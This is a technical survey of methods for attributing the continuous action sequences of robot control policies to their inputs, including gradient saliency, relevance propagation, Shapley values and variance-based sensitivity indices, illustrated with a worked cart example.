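# Attributing the continuous action sequences of learned agents to their inputs

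## What changes when the output is a sequence of actions

An attribution assigns each input of a model a number for how much that input contributed to a chosen output. Most attribution methods come from work on image classifiers, which take in one picture and return one answer. Their inputs are pixels, and the chosen output is usually the score of one class. A learned agent that controls a machine returns real numbers, such as motor torques or small displacements of a robot's hand. It does so many times during a task, and each action changes what the agent's sensors record next. Researchers have proposed several ways to attribute such behaviour to the agent's inputs, and they disagree about what the attributions should describe. Much of the disagreement comes from properties of the agent's output that a classifier's output does not have.

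### A robot arm and its policy

A policy is the learned function that maps an agent's observation, meaning whatever its sensors and user supply at that moment, to its next action or actions. Kim, Finn and Liang (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained policies for a simulated Franka Panda, a single robot arm with a gripper. The observation is a camera image and a written instruction, and in some versions also readings of the joint angles and the gripper. Roboticists call a policy with such inputs a vision-language-action model, or VLA. For each step, these policies output an action vector of seven numbers: three for shifting the hand, three for turning it, and one for opening or closing the gripper.

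One call to this policy produces eight such vectors, which the arm executes in order before the policy receives another image. A block of future action vectors like this is called an action chunk, and here it holds 56 numbers. *PrT-Flow* (2026) describes a more general scheme in which the policy predicts several consecutive actions, the robot executes only the first few, and the policy plans again from the latest observations.

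A rollout is one complete run of the policy in its environment, from the starting state until the run ends in success or failure. During a rollout, the policy and the environment form a closed loop, in which each action changes the scene and the changed scene supplies the next observation. Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026), in *Physical AI*, illustrate this with a robot that has to find a cup, wash it and put it in a given place. If the gripper closes and misses the cup, the commands may still have been plausible, but completing the task depends on their physical effects, and the policy has to choose its next action with an empty gripper. The cause could be an outdated estimate of the cup's position, an unsuitable grasp or a late movement. The miss alone does not show which, and this makes it hard to trace the failure back to an input.

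### The classifier case

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, ranked the pixels of a picture by their influence on the score of a class. If the score were a weighted sum of pixel values, the size of each weight would measure the importance of its pixel. A deep network is not linear, so they took the derivative of the score with respect to every pixel, which gives the weights of a linear approximation near that picture, and displayed the absolute values as a saliency map. The bright pixels helped show where the object was. In a 2013 competition to draw boxes around objects, a procedure that started from these maps had an error of 46.4% without training on any annotated boxes, compared with 29.9% for the winner. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) describes a later method, Grad-CAM, which also starts from the gradient of the class score but takes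 it at a late layer of the network and produces a coarser map.

The class score suits this purpose partly because the label settles which output to explain, and partly because the score has a natural zero. Letzgus, Wagner and colleagues (2021), in *Toward Explainable AI for Regression Models*, show the second point with a linear classifier, f(x) = Σ wᵢxᵢ + b. Pick a reference input x̃ on the decision boundary, where f(x̃) = 0. The score then becomes

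f(x) = Σ wᵢ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ),

and each term of the sum is the contribution of one input. An input with weight 3 that lies 2 units above its reference contributes 6. The weight alone measures sensitivity, and in a linear model it would be 3 for every picture. By this standard a saliency map is closer to a sensitivity than to a contribution, a distinction that matters again for robots.

Even for a classifier, the analyst must choose whether to use the raw class score or the probability the network computes from it. Simonyan and colleagues maximised the raw score when they generated synthetic images to represent a class, because the probability can also rise when the scores of other classes fall.

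### Five differences

The network of Simonyan and colleagues had a thousand outputs, and the class label determined which one to explain. The arm executes all 56 numbers in an action chunk, so no single output is the obvious one to explain. An analyst can attribute each number separately, the total effort, the hand's final position, or the success of the task, and the results may disagree. The output functional is the rule that turns an action sequence or a rollout into the quantity being attributed, and with a robot the analyst has to supply it. Langbein, Koenen and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Hilbert-Valued Functional Decomposition Framework for Explaining Time-Dependent Outputs* that feature-based explanations mostly assume a single number as output, and that in practice people apply them to longer outputs one point at a time.

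Action values also have signs and units. A negative class score counts as evidence against the class, but a negative displacement is a move to the left, which is no weaker than a move to the right. In *Explaining the Decisions of Deep Policy Networks for Robotic Manipulations*, Kim and Choi (2023) found that the methods they wanted to borrow assume positive inputs and outputs, whereas joint positions and motor torques centre on zero. When some torques are positive and others negative, the contributions cancel as they are propagated back through the network. They add that a robot's hand does not move in direct proportion to the torque at each joint, because the movement also depends on the number of links beyond the joint. Equal torques at different joints can therefore move the hand by different amounts.

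An action for an arm like the Panda combines displacements, rotations and a gripper opening, which cannot be added together without some conversion. In *IMPACT-VLA*, Kim and Park (2026) divide each action channel by its standard deviation over a successful run when they look for changes in the motion. This makes the channels comparable, but it also lets a slight wobble in a nearly still channel count for as much as a full reach in another. Real-valued predictions also lack a decision boundary to serve as a natural zero, so Letzgus and colleagues say the analyst must choose the reference value with care, and they discourage applying classifier methods to such outputs without adaptation. A hand displacement of zero means no movement, but a joint angle of zero may be an arbitrary posture.

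Successive actions resemble one another. Pertsch, Stachowicz and colleagues (2025), in *FAST*, trained a small network to predict a smooth curve, sampling the same curve at anywhere from 25 to 800 points. With a simple step-by-step encoding, the prediction error rose steeply with the sampling rate, until the network merely copied the first value. They explain that each new step of a smooth signal adds less information as the steps get shorter. Separate explanations of the steps in an eight-step chunk are therefore not independent pieces of evidence. If someone adds them up, doubling the control rate can inflate the total even though the robot makes the same movement. The components of each action also depend on one another. Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Boltz-Flow*, stress that position, orientation and gripper motion must stay coordinated over a whole chunk. For example, closing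 the gripper is of little use unless the hand is already at the cup.

The largest difference from a classifier is the closed loop, in which a policy's actions affect its later inputs. The image a robot's camera records at step 20 depends partly on what the policy did at step 1, whereas labelling a photograph does not change it. In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) measured how strongly early differences carry forward on twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added a small error to one action and tracked the gap between the disturbed and undisturbed runs, either replaying the remaining actions unchanged or letting the policy replan at every step. On a lifting task with replayed actions, the gap clearly grew over 24 steps when starting from 21.1% of the recorded states and clearly shrank from none. For the rest, the change was too small or too uncertain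 to classify. Over the first 8 steps alone, the gap clearly grew from 69.7% of the states, because the two runs tend to separate quickly and then stay a roughly constant distance apart. Replanning at every step often stopped the clear growth but seldom made the gap shrink.

Much larger errors are possible in theory. In *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous*, Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie (2025) prove that they can occur even when the system damps every disturbance on its own. In some such control problems, any smooth, deterministic policy that learns only from an expert's recordings makes an execution error exponentially larger, in the number of steps, than its error on those recordings. This is a worst case, and policies that predict chunks of actions or sample their actions at random did considerably better in the paper's simulations. Goyal's measurements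 are the better guide to ordinary robot tasks, and they are enough to show that the effect of an input at one step depends on how many later steps one counts and on whether the policy is allowed to react in between.

Finally, the policy may be random. Many recent VLAs use flow matching, which transforms random noise into an action chunk in a few steps, so the same image and instruction can lead to different actions. In *Online Evolution Strategy for Flow-Matching VLA Policies via Self-Supervised Trajectory Distribution Optimization*, Yao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) repeatedly restarted a robot from the same situation with fresh noise. It sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed, because slight differences at the start accumulate through the loop. Jiang and colleagues trained a separate module to pick starting noise to fit the observation, without changing the weights of the VLA, π0.5. This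 raised success on the LIBERO benchmark from 94.65% to 98.55%, removing nearly three quarters of the failures.

An analyst who compares one run with the camera image and one run without it may therefore attribute to the camera a difference caused by noise. Goyal guards against this by using the same random draws for both runs in each pair. Another way is to average over many runs, but the attribution then describes the policy's typical behaviour rather than one particular rollout.

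### A cart that moves three times

The running example is a cart on a line, because a robot arm is too complicated for checking by hand what a method computes. The cart is at position x, and a sensor gives the position g of a goal. At each of three steps, the policy outputs the action a = (g − x)/2, which moves the cart half the remaining distance, to x + a. The start x₀ and the goal g vary independently between runs, each with mean 0 and variance 1.

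| Step | Position before | Action | Position after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x₀ | (g − x₀)/2 | (g + x₀)/2 |
| 2 | (g + x₀)/2 | (g − x₀)/4 | (3g + x₀)/4 |
| 3 | (3g + x₀)/4 | (g − x₀)/8 | (7g + x₀)/8 |

Each row follows from the one above it. At the second step, for instance, the remaining distance is g − (g + x₀)/2 = (g − x₀)/2, and half of that is (g − x₀)/4. A cart that starts at 0 with its goal at 1 moves by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 and stops at 7/8.

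Even this small cart shows most of the features that cause trouble on a robot. It produces three actions and a final position, and no rule determines which of these to explain. The actions are negative whenever the goal lies to the left. Each action is half the one before, so the first determines the second and third. The table also shows the effect of the loop, since g and x start out independent, but by the second step the goal makes up half of the position reading. The cart lacks mixed units and randomness.

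### The Shapley value

Several methods share one formula from game theory, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide a joint gain among players. Let v(S) be what a group S of players achieves without the others, and let n be the number of players. The Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ],

where the sum runs over all groups S that do not contain i, and |S| is the size of the group. The second bracket is what i adds on joining S. The first is the probability that exactly the members of S arrive before i if the players arrive in random order. The value is therefore a player's marginal contribution averaged over every order of arrival.

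Suppose two players, A and B, earn 10 and 20 alone, 50 together, and nothing if neither plays. If A arrives first, A adds 10 and B adds 40. If B arrives first, B adds 20 and A adds 30. The averages are 20 for A and 30 for B, which sum to 50. The players earn 20 of that total only when both play, and the formula gives each player half of that 20.

Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, list the four conditions that only this division satisfies. The shares add up to the whole gain, players who always add the same amount get the same share, a player who never adds anything gets zero, and the shares in a weighted sum of two games are the same weighted sums of the shares in each game. For a model, the players are its inputs, and v(S) is the output when only the inputs in S are known. A trained model does not define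 v(S) when some inputs are missing, because it needs a value for every input to give an output.

### Four views

The simplest approach explains a single action, as Kim and Choi do when they trace the torques at one step back to the camera image and joint readings. Sensitivity analysis varies the inputs over a range and measures the share of the output's variance that each one accounts for, called its Sobol index. Beechey and colleagues apply the Shapley value to an agent's observed features to seek a fair division of credit among them. Kim and Park replace an input during part of a task, rerun the task from the start, and also use the Shapley formula to divide credit for the task's success.

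The views differ on five points. The first is which quantity to compute from a trajectory. For the cart, it could be the first action, the total distance travelled or the final position. The second is masking, which means replacing an input with something else, such as a zero, an average or a value from another run. The third is how to treat interactions, the parts of an effect that arise only when inputs act together, like the extra 20 from A and B as a pair. The fourth is how to treat the loop. A change has a direct effect when all later actions are held fixed, and a total effect, which can be larger or smaller, when later actions may respond. The fifth is how to test the result. Kim and Choi note that no ground truth exists for how much an input contributed, so a test has to assess faithfulness, the degree to which an attribution matches what happens when someone changes the inputs it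 names.

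## Explaining the action of the moment

The simplest way to explain a robot's behaviour is to work out how a single action depends on the observation that preceded it. This approach also suits a policy without memory, which receives only the current observation, so earlier events can affect its action only through what the sensors record now. Knowing how the action depends on the observation, for every possible observation, would describe such a policy completely. The rest of a rollout depends on the environment, such as the friction of the table or the weight of the cup, and an explanation of one action leaves it out.

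The approach also takes little computation. Computing the derivative of one number with respect to every pixel takes a single forward and backward pass through the network, while re-running the task takes at least one whole rollout for each input the analyst changes. The analyst needs only the network and a recorded observation, and so can explain a failure from last week's log without a simulator and without returning the robot to its earlier position. However, the derivative has to be of one number, and a policy may output a chunk of 56 numbers. Researchers have reduced such outputs to a single scalar in quite different ways.

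### Gradients and blurred patches

The saliency maps of Simonyan and colleagues can be applied to policies with little change. If a policy turns inputs x into action values a, the derivatives ∂aₖ/∂xᵢ form a table called the Jacobian, with one row for each action value and one column for each input. For the cart, a = (g − x)/2, so the table has a single row, with 0.5 for the goal g and −0.5 for the position x. These numbers are the same at every step because the cart's policy is linear, whereas in a deep network they change with the observation.

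Researchers used such maps early on to study agents that play Atari games. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, found the maps hard to interpret. The gradient gives the combination of tiny pixel changes that would alter the output fastest, which seldom resembles anything the game could display. They instead proposed perturbation saliency, which changes part of the picture in a visually sensible way and measures how much the output changes.

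Their agents received the game as a grey image of 80 by 80 pixels. The network produced a score for each possible action, and also an estimate of the points still to come. To rate one location in a frame I, the method blends in a blurred copy of the frame around that location, which gives an altered frame I′. It leaves all earlier frames as they were. The saliency of the location is

S = ½ ‖π(I) − π(I′)‖²,

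where π(I) and π(I′) are the lists of action scores before and after the blur. Repeating this every five pixels produces a map, at a cost of 256 runs of the network per frame. A blur over the ball in Pong, for example, leaves the ball on the screen but makes its position less certain.

In one test, researchers trained agents to copy an expert's moves and added pixels at the top of the screen that revealed the expert's move. Control agents had random pixels in the same place. The researchers could not tell the two kinds of agent apart by watching them play, but the maps showed a clear difference. Of 31 students who compared two such agents, 35.5% picked the control as more robust after watching plain videos, and 58.1% did after seeing the maps. The method can therefore find an input that an agent relies on heavily, at least when the input is in one place.

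Greydanus and colleagues' interpretation of a strong Pong agent is less secure. As the ball approached, the saliency map highlighted the agent's own paddle and hardly anything else, and they concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that exploited a predictable opponent. But the network had a memory and the blur affected only one frame, so the memory may still have held the ball's course from earlier frames.

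Even with a handful of discrete actions, they had to choose what to measure. They used the raw action scores because probabilities gave less sharp maps. They also drew a separate map for the estimate of future points, and this map often highlighted other parts of the screen. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that when an agent chooses actions by their estimated value, each output combines how good the situation is with how good the action is in that situation. Blurring an enemy could raise every output equally, which would make a bright spot on the map without favouring any action. The formula for S also works for motor commands, but it then adds squared metres to squared radians and does not show whether an input pushed the hand left or right.

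### Relevance propagation and negative torques

Relevance propagation starts from the value of an output and divides it among the inputs, one layer at a time. If an output of 4 is the sum of 3 from one unit in the layer below and 1 from another, those units receive relevances of 3 and 1. The method then divides each unit's relevance among the units below it in the same way, until it reaches the inputs. A common version, the z⁺ rule, counts only connections with positive weights, so every share of a positive output is positive.

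Relevance from torques of opposite sign cancels. A hidden unit that receives a relevance of 2 from one torque and −2 from another ends up with zero, although it drives both joints. Kim and Choi therefore take the absolute value of a negative torque and flip the signs of the weights that lead into it. A torque of −4 made up of contributions of −3 and −1 becomes 4, and the units below receive relevances of 3 and 1.

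A similar change handles negative inputs. A joint angle of −0.5 with a weight of −2 contributes +1, which the z⁺ rule would ignore because the weight is negative. Flipping both signs gives 0.5 × 2, the same contribution through a positive weight. After these changes, the relevance measures how much an input contributed to the size of the torques but no longer shows in which direction the input pushed them.

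An arm has several joints, so Kim and Choi needed a way to combine an input's relevances for the different joint torques. For each torque τⱼ on its own, they used the arm's equations of motion to compute the distance Δpⱼ that the hand would move, and they gave the joint a weight αⱼ proportional to Δpⱼ/τⱼ. The input's overall relevance is the sum over joints of αⱼ times its relevance for that joint's torque.

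The scalar Kim and Choi explain is in effect the total movement of the hand, so torques that would move the hand in opposite directions add up instead of cancelling. The weights also depend on the mechanics of the arm, which means the explanation is no longer about the policy alone. Where the mechanics are unknown, they set every weight to 1.

### Four tasks for a robot arm

In the policies Kim and Choi studied, the first layers reduce the camera image to a set of feature points, each a location in the picture. Later layers combine these points with the joint readings and output the torques. Kim and Choi trained a separate policy for each of three simulated tasks, and one for a real two-armed Baxter robot that had to bring a block in its right hand to its left hand. The Baxter policy had no readings from the left arm, so it could locate the target only through the camera. The table gives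 the approximate division of relevance, averaged over a run.

| Task | Arm | Image | Joint and hand readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reaching | Simulated, two joints | 20% | 80% |
| Peg insertion | Simulated, seven joints | 60% | 40% |
| Door opening | Simulated, seven joints | 30% | 70% |
| Reaching | Real Baxter robot | 35% | 65% |

Because nobody knows the true relevances, Kim and Choi compared three methods. Deep Taylor Decomposition uses the z⁺ rule, which follows from approximating each layer by a linear function around a point where the layer's output is zero. Relative Attributing Propagation also tracks negative influence, and separates highly relevant units from highly irrelevant ones. Guided Backpropagation computes a gradient but discards every negative signal as it passes back through the network. They multiplied its result by the input so that, like the other two methods, it gives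 contributions rather than sensitivities.

The three methods gave slightly different ratios but agreed on the broad pattern. For example, all three ranked joint position first in door opening and in the Baxter task, and velocity last throughout. This agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because each method works backwards through the same network and involves multiplying by the input.

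The balance also shifted during a run. In all four tasks, the relevance of the image started high and then declined, while that of joint position rose steeply. Kim and Choi explain that the arm starts in a similar posture whatever the target, so at first only the image can show where to go. Later, the posture shows which of a few learned paths the arm is following. They add that their training algorithm encourages this, because it trains the network to follow paths computed from joint readings alone. If so, the shift may be specific to policies trained on only a few situations, such as the four in each simulated task.

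Multiplying each derivative by its input can also make a policy's dependence on that input seem to change when it hasn't. When the cart starts at 0 with its goal at 1, the goal contributes 0.5 at every step, while the position contributes 0, then −0.25, then −0.375. In absolute terms, the position's share rises from zero to a third and then to 43%, although the policy depends on position in the same way throughout. The shares also depend on the point from which position is measured. If the start is labelled 10 and the goal 11, the position's share is already 48% at the first step. Some of the shift on the robots, and some of the ratios in the table, could likewise reflect where zero is set for the joint angles.

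Kim and Choi got firmer evidence by moving the target partway through a run to a random place between the positions used in training. They tracked the relevance of each input with Deep Taylor Decomposition. The relevance of joint position dropped suddenly, while that of the image and of velocity rose. After several steps, the relevance of joint position recovered and that of velocity fell again. Joint angles hardly change in one step, so the choice of zero does not explain the drop. The policy appears to have used the image again when the old path no longer led to the target, though the test does not establish that the sizes of the relevances were right.

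The heatmaps were more puzzling. In the reaching task, some relevance fell on two points far from the target, and in peg insertion a point on the desk scored highly. In door opening, points unrelated to the task scored highest. The policies still completed every task, so Kim and Choi conclude that a policy can succeed without referring to the relevant parts of the image. Another explanation is that these points lie on a background that never changes. A constant input can add a fixed amount to a torque, and so receive relevance, without making the arm act differently from one run to the next. Covering the points and running the arm would help to distinguish these explanations.

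In *Identifying Important Sensory Feedback for Learning Locomotion Skills*, Yu, Yang and colleagues (2023) applied integrated gradients at each time step to policies that controlled four-legged robots using 64 inputs. This method moves the inputs gradually from a reference to their actual values, averages the output's gradient along the way, and multiplies each input's average by the distance that input has moved. These contributions add up to the difference between the output at the reference and the actual output. The most important inputs changed with the robot's posture and the phase of its gait. New policies trained on the key inputs alone performed about as well as the originals. This confirms that those inputs carry enough information for walking, which is useful when deciding what sensors to fit. It is weaker evidence about the original policies, which may have relied on the other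 inputs as well.

### Scalars for larger policies

By 2026, researchers were applying the same derivatives to policies with billions of weights, mostly to check whether a modification had made the actions depend more on the right inputs. In *STAR*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that the last layers of π0.5 responded less to the object the robot was meant to handle than the middle layers did. They changed how the last third of the layers combine their updates, so that more of the earlier response survived, and used a gradient map to check whether the final action depended more on the object.

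To obtain a scalar, the method averages the actions in a chunk into one vector u and computes its direction d = u/‖u‖. It then differentiates s = u · d with d held fixed. The derivative of s with respect to a pixel measures how much a small change in that pixel would strengthen or weaken the average action along its current direction. The object's score is the sum of the absolute derivatives over its pixels, divided by the same sum over the whole image.

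Holding the direction d fixed hides any influence at right angles to it. If the hand is moving straight ahead, a pixel that would make it veer left gets a score of zero. Such pixels may matter most when a robot has to choose between two cups. Averaging also hides motion, because a chunk that moves the hand out and back again has an average displacement close to zero.

The modification raised the object's share on all five parts of LIBERO-PRO, a benchmark that alters the scenes, objects and instructions of the older LIBERO tasks. The success rate rose on only two parts, from 6.8% to 18.8% on the one with changed tasks and slightly on the one with changed objects. It fell by 0.2 to 2 percentage points on the other three.

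Zhao and colleagues also painted over the object with the image's average colour and measured the relative change in the network's internal state near the output. This perturbation test uses a different scalar and takes one call to the network, without moving the arm. The change was 5.6% in the original policy and 8.7% in the modified one. In the original, hiding the object had 1.8 times the effect of hiding a similar number of pixels elsewhere, so the measure reflected more than a general reaction to damaged images. The network's attention maps, which people often read as explanations, looked almost the same before and after the modification.

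Policies that generate actions from noise raise a further problem, because the image influences the result at several stages. *What Visual Representations Do World Action Models Need?* (2026) studies policies built from video generators, which predict future camera images along with actions. It compares ways of giving these policies extra image features from a separate vision network. The policy turns noise into actions in ten steps, and the researchers differentiate through all ten while holding the noise fixed. The derivative therefore covers every route from the current features to the final action for that draw of noise.

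The chunk here has 32 vectors of seven numbers. The researchers group the outputs into translation, rotation and gripper opening to avoid mixing units, and take the root mean square of the gradient lengths within each group. To avoid the 224 backward passes needed to compute every gradient, they add up each group's outputs with random plus and minus signs and differentiate the sum. In the square of that derivative, the products of different outputs' gradients cancel on average, which leaves the sum of the squared gradient lengths. Eight or sixteen such random sums per group were enough for an estimate.

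One study compared four designs at nine moments from three recorded runs. The design that joined the extra features to the model's own image channels had higher sensitivities for translation and rotation. It also had the best average success rate, 81.5%, which was 5.1 percentage points above the next design. This suggests a link between sensitivity and success, but an erratic policy would have high sensitivities too. The sensitivities also cannot separate the direct use of current features from their use in predicting future ones. A separate comparison indicates that prediction mattered more. The policy succeeded in 81.9% of trials when it only predicted future features, 76.5% when it only received current ones, and 84.0% when it did both.

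In *An Informational Curse of Horizon in Goal-Conditioned Policy Learning*, Zhou, Dong and Kao (2026) ask whether a policy uses its goal at all. Their policies receive a state and a goal, and learn from recordings in which a later state serves as the goal. They compute one Jacobian for the state and one for the goal, add up the absolute derivatives in each, and report the goal's share of the total. This share fell as training used more distant goals, even when they measured it with a nearby goal. A small share is not always a fault because, as they point out, changing where a cube should end up need not affect a robot that has yet to pick it up.

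The choice of scalar has a firmer basis in one special case, when a policy adds random noise of fixed variance σ² to its action. The sum of the squared derivatives divided by σ² then equals the trace of the Fisher information matrix, a standard measure of how quickly a probability distribution changes with its inputs. This number describes the whole distribution of actions, but it still depends on the units of the inputs. Zhou and colleagues also stress that a Jacobian describes only small changes around one observation.

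Zhou and colleagues also grouped the derivatives by object while a policy moved three cubes in turn. A standard policy spread its sensitivity over all the cubes and failed at the first. A second policy, trained to match the state Jacobian of one that had practised only with nearby goals, was most sensitive to whichever cube it was handling, and completed the task. To check that the difference did not come simply from one policy failing, they repeated the measurement along a scripted, correct trajectory and saw the same pattern. Across the three-cube tasks, training to match the Jacobian raised the success rate from 4% to 30%. Performance improved when they changed the derivatives, which is better evidence that the sensitivities matter than a map alone, although the added training may have had other effects.

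### What the cart's gradient leaves out

The cart's gradient of 0.5 describes only the immediate effect of the goal reading on the next action. If the reading rose by one unit now, with the cart where it is, the next action would rise by exactly half a unit. This is true at all three steps, and it would help an engineer who wanted to know how the policy reacts to a faulty sensor.

However, if the goal is one unit further away throughout the run, the three actions grow by 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. By the second step, the cart has moved further towards the new goal, which offsets half of the goal's effect on the action. The three gradients add up to 1.5, but the final position shifts by only 7/8. This difference can't be found from the policy's derivatives alone, because it comes from how the cart's actions change its position.

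The gradient also does not reflect how much an input varies in practice. It is 0.5 whether the goals differ between runs by a centimetre or by ten metres, but in the first case the goal may explain almost none of what the cart does. Unlike a gradient at a single observation, squared gradients averaged over a realistic range of inputs can put an upper limit on the share of the variation that an input accounts for.

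## Explaining how the output varies over a range of inputs

Variance-based sensitivity analysis measures the variance of a model's output over a probability distribution of inputs, and divides that variance among the inputs. The analyst specifies the distribution to reflect how much the inputs vary in practice, such as the goals and starting positions a robot will meet in a month of work. Engineers developed the method for simulations of physical systems. It needs only the model's outputs for chosen inputs, so the model can be a single call to a policy or a whole rollout, including the environment.

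### Dividing the variance

Suppose an output Y = f(X₁, …, X_d) has a finite variance and depends on d independent inputs. A decomposition that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding introduced in 1948 writes it as a sum of terms for single inputs, pairs and larger groups:

f(X) = f₀ + Σ fᵢ(Xᵢ) + Σ fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) + … + f₁₂…d(X₁, …, X_d).

The constant f₀ is the mean output. To find the term for one input, hold that input at a given value, average the output over all the others, and subtract the mean. This gives fᵢ(Xᵢ) = E[Y | Xᵢ] − f₀. The term for a pair is whatever their joint average adds to the separate terms:

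fᵢⱼ(Xᵢ, Xⱼ) = E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] − fᵢ(Xᵢ) − fⱼ(Xⱼ) − f₀.

Larger groups follow the same pattern, and the last term makes the sum exact.

Apart from f₀, every term averages to zero over any one of its own inputs. In the pair term, for example, averaging E[Y | Xᵢ, Xⱼ] over Xⱼ gives E[Y | Xᵢ], which equals f₀ + fᵢ. The term fⱼ averages to zero, so nothing remains. This step relies on independence, because otherwise the distribution of Xⱼ would change with Xᵢ. Now take the product of two different terms. At least one of them contains an input that the other lacks, and averaging over that input first gives zero. All the cross products therefore vanish from the variance, which leaves

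Var(Y) = Σ Var(fᵢ) + Σ Var(fᵢⱼ) + … + Var(f₁₂…d).

On a robot, the camera image and the joint readings usually change together, and the variances then no longer add up in this way.

The first-order index of an input is the share of its own term:

Sᵢ = Var(E[Y | Xᵢ]) / Var(Y).

It equals the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if someone learned the value of Xᵢ. The total index adds up the shares of all the terms that contain Xᵢ. With X₋ᵢ for all the other inputs, this comes to

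Tᵢ = E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)] / Var(Y),

the fraction of the variance that would remain, on average, if someone knew everything except Xᵢ. The first-order indices sum to at most 1. The total indices sum to at least 1, because a joint term counts in full for each of its members.

For the cart, the first action is g/2 − x/2. No term combines the goal g and the position x, so each has a first-order index and a total index of 0.5. Suppose the user can also choose a speed setting s, which is 0.5 or 1.5 with equal probability, and the action becomes s(g − x)/2. The variance of the action is now 5/8, and the indices are as follows.

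| Input | First-order index | Total index |
|---|---|---|
| Goal g | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Position x | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Speed setting s | 0 | 0.2 |

The cart moves three times as far at the fast setting as at the slow one, but the speed setting has a first-order index of zero. The goal lies to the left as often as to the right, so the average action is zero at either speed. Checking whether a policy ignores an input therefore requires the total index.

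### Estimating the indices

Pick-and-freeze, the usual way to estimate the indices, relies on the fact that the squared difference between two independent draws from the same distribution is on average twice the variance. The analyst draws two tables of random inputs, A and B, each with one row for each of N trials and one column for each of d inputs. For each input i, the analyst then makes a table Cᵢ by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.

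Each row of Cᵢ differs from the same row of A only in input i, so half the average of [f(A) − f(Cᵢ)]² estimates E[Var(Y | X₋ᵢ)], the numerator of the total index. Each row of Cᵢ shares only input i with the same row of B, so half the average of [f(B) − f(Cᵢ)]² estimates the variance that remains when only Xᵢ is known. Subtracting this from Var(Y) gives the numerator of the first-order index.

For the original cart, suppose a row of A has x = 0.2 and g = 1, and the same row of B has x = −0.6 and g = 0.4. The row of C for the goal then has x = 0.2 and g = 0.4. The actions for A, B and C are 0.4, 0.5 and 0.1. Those for A and C differ by 0.3, so this row contributes 0.3²/2 = 0.045 to the estimate for the goal's total index. Over many rows the average approaches 0.25, half of the action's variance of 0.5.

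The procedure evaluates the model on A, on B and on d further tables, which makes N(d + 2) evaluations. Yu and colleagues' walking policies had 64 inputs, so with N = 1,000 the analyst would need 66,000 evaluations. A small network can do this quickly if each evaluation is one call to the policy. If each is a 20-second rollout on a real robot, the robot would have to run continuously for 15 days. Grouping the inputs reduces the number of evaluations, because the decomposition works equally well for blocks of inputs. Three blocks would need only 5,000 evaluations, but the analyst would no longer learn which joint's reading mattered.

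For a policy or environment with random elements, one option is to average over repeated runs before computing the indices. Kouye, Mazo and colleagues (2023), in *Exploiting deterministic algorithms to perform global sensitivity analysis*, instead treat the random numbers as another input, so the noise has indices of its own. They prove that the first-order indices of the ordinary inputs and the total index of the noise depend only on the distribution of outputs at each setting of the ordinary inputs. The total indices of the ordinary inputs can also depend on how the program turns random numbers into outputs.

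Two VLAs that generate actions from noise could produce the same distribution of actions in every situation and still differ in the camera's total index. For a simpler case, let the goal g be −1 or 1 with equal probability, and let z be normal noise with mean 0 and variance 1. One policy outputs g + z and another outputs g + gz. For either goal, the two policies produce the same distribution of actions, because z and −z have the same distribution. The goal's first-order index is 0.5 for both, but its total index is 0.5 for the first policy and 1 for the second.

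### Indices over time

An analyst can compute an index for every moment of a run. The table gives these indices for the cart's position, with the starting position x₀ and the goal as the two inputs.

| After step | Position | Variance | Part due to the goal | Goal's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (g + x₀)/2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (3g + x₀)/4 | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.90 |
| 3 | (7g + x₀)/8 | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.98 |

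The plain average of the three shares is 0.79. Dividing the total variance due to the goal by the total variance gives 101/122, or 0.83, because the later positions vary more and so carry more weight. For each of the three actions, the goal's share is 0.5 because the action is a multiple of g − x₀, even though the goal accounts for nearly all the variation in the cart's final position.

Alexanderian, Gremaud and Smith (2017), in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis for time-dependent processes*, explain why a curve of separate indices can mislead. Each index is a fraction of the variance at its own moment, so an input can look more important at a moment when the variance is small, even if it contributes less variance in absolute terms. In their example of an oscillator whose swings die away, the index of the damping rate rises with time, and they attribute most of this rise to the shrinking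 variance.

The larger example is a simulated cholera epidemic, which starts with one infected person in a population of 10,000 and lasts 250 weeks. Eight parameters vary by up to 10% either way, and the output is the number of people infected. The variance of the output reaches about 100,000 earlier in the epidemic, when the rate of births and deaths contributes almost nothing to it. Near the end, that rate appears to become important according to the separate indices, but the variance is then at most about 1.

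Alexanderian and colleagues therefore add up the variance due to an input over the whole period and divide it by the total variance added up in the same way. By this measure, the birth and death rate is unimportant. To compare this measure with the indices at the final moment, they fixed some parameters at their usual values and varied the rest. When they varied the four parameters that this measure ranked highest, the simulation reproduced the spread of infections well throughout the epidemic. When they used the final indices to choose which parameters to vary, it did so only as the epidemic settled down. They also found that about six hundred simulations were enough to fit polynomial approximations from which they could compute the indices accurately.

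Separate indices are also highly redundant between close dates and can miss interesting features of the dynamics, according to *Multivariate global sensitivity analysis for discrete-time models*. In *Multivariate sensitivity analysis to measure global contribution of input factors*, Lamboni, Monod and Makowski (2011) use principal component analysis to find a few curves that, added in different amounts, reproduce most of the variation between runs. They compute indices for the amount of each curve, then combine these into one index per input. For example, one curve might describe how far a hand travels and another how late it starts moving, and different inputs could drive the two. When all the curves are included, the combined index equals the variance-weighted one, as Alexanderian and colleagues show for the general case.

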